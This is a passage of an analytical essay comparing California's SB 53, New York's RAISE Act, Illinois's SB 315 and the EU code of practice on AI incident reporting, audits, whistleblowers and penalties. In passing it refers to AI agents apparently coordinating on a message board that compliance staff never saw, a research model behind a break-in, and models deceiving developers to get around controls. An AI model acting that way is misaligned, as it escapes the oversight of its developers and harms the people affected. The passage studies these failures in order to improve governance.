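Unlike the engineers' warning before Challenger's last launch, this one reached the top of NASA. The new arrangements had improved the flow of information, but Griffin, the administrator, could still overrule both officials. This may be reasonable, since somebody has to make the final decision, and he at least knew what risk he was accepting.

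All 22 shuttle flights after Columbia returned safely. NASA had lost two shuttles in the 113 flights up to and including Columbia's last. At that rate, there was about a 68% chance of 22 safe flights in a row without any improvement, so the flight record is only weak evidence that the reforms helped. NASA also redesigned the tank and inspected each shuttle in orbit, which makes it even harder to credit the independent authorities with the safe flights.

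### What the new laws require

NASA's officials could object because their employer had given them that role. Laws can give outsiders some powers that don't depend on the company's consent. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. The European Union's code of practice is a set of voluntary commitments that developers can sign to help show they comply with the EU AI Act.

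Neither California's SB 53 nor New York's law requires an independent audit, though SB 53 makes large developers publish a safety framework and explain how they use outside assessors. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes Illinois's SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028. It otherwise resembles the other two state laws. Companies that sign the EU code agree to have independent evaluators test their riskiest models, unless a model is similar to one already known to be safe or they can't find a qualified evaluator.

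California allows 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. New York allows 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The EU code allows 2 to 15 days for a first report, depending on the harm, with 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

The definition of a reportable incident may matter more than the deadline. Under SB 53, loss of control of a model counts if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls also counts, but only if this happens outside a test designed to elicit it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, so it is debatable whether OpenAI had to report it. OpenAI disclosed its role a day after discovering it, well within the usual limits of 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. The longer delay came earlier,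 when staff saw warning signs but didn't recognize how serious they were.

SB 53 requires developers to describe how they protect unreleased model weights from insiders and outsiders, and New York's requirements are similar. The EU code is more specific and includes background checks on people with access to the weights. These measures mostly address theft, so they would do little to stop an employee from changing a chatbot's instructions or an executive from waiving a test.

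**Whistleblowers.** SB 53 protects employees who work on critical safety risks if they report a serious danger to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it. But the law does not cover contractors, and its protections do not extend to reports made to outside evaluators such as METR. That second gap matters because the October dismissals at OpenAI included METR's technical contact. New York's law has no whistleblower protections, so employees there rely on general labor law. Signatories of the EU code promise not to retaliate against staff who take safety concerns to the authorities, and EU whistleblower law now covers breaches of the AI Act.

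All four systems still leave much of the planning to developers. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a governance framework to align its practices with California's law and the EU code. It covered loss of control, security and incident response. Around the same time, an internal team saw OpenAI's agents using their message board, but this warning did not reach the people responsible for following the framework, so they could not act on it.

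| Law or code | What it adds | Shared causes it leaves largely untouched |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Published frameworks, incident reports and protection for safety staff | Release deadlines, executive overrides, contractors' fear of speaking up |
| New York's RAISE Act | Faster incident reports | Release deadlines, executive overrides, employees' fear of speaking up |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Annual independent audits | Deadlines between audits, shared suppliers, models that persuade staff |
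| EU code of practice | Outside testing, insider security and protection for staff | Rivalry between developers, shared suppliers, executive overrides |

The penalties also differ. California can fine developers up to $1 million per violation, and New York can fine them up to the same amount for a first violation. That is less than the lowest estimate of OpenAI's computing costs for investigating the Hugging Face break-in, so the fines alone are unlikely to persuade a large developer to delay a release. The EU can fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue, and the European Commission can restrict a model or order its withdrawal from the market. But the AI Act mainly covers models that companies place on the EU market, so it is less certain how far it applies to a research model that never leaves the company, like the one behind most of the July attack.

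Illinois's audits will be more useful if auditors can look beyond the week of their visit. In the example of a company that is calm in some weeks and under pressure in others, an auditor who arrives in a random week has an 80% chance of finding the company calm, and a company that chooses the date can make that almost certain. Auditors should therefore ask for records from the last weeks before each release, including canceled tests, waived reviews and unanswered alerts.
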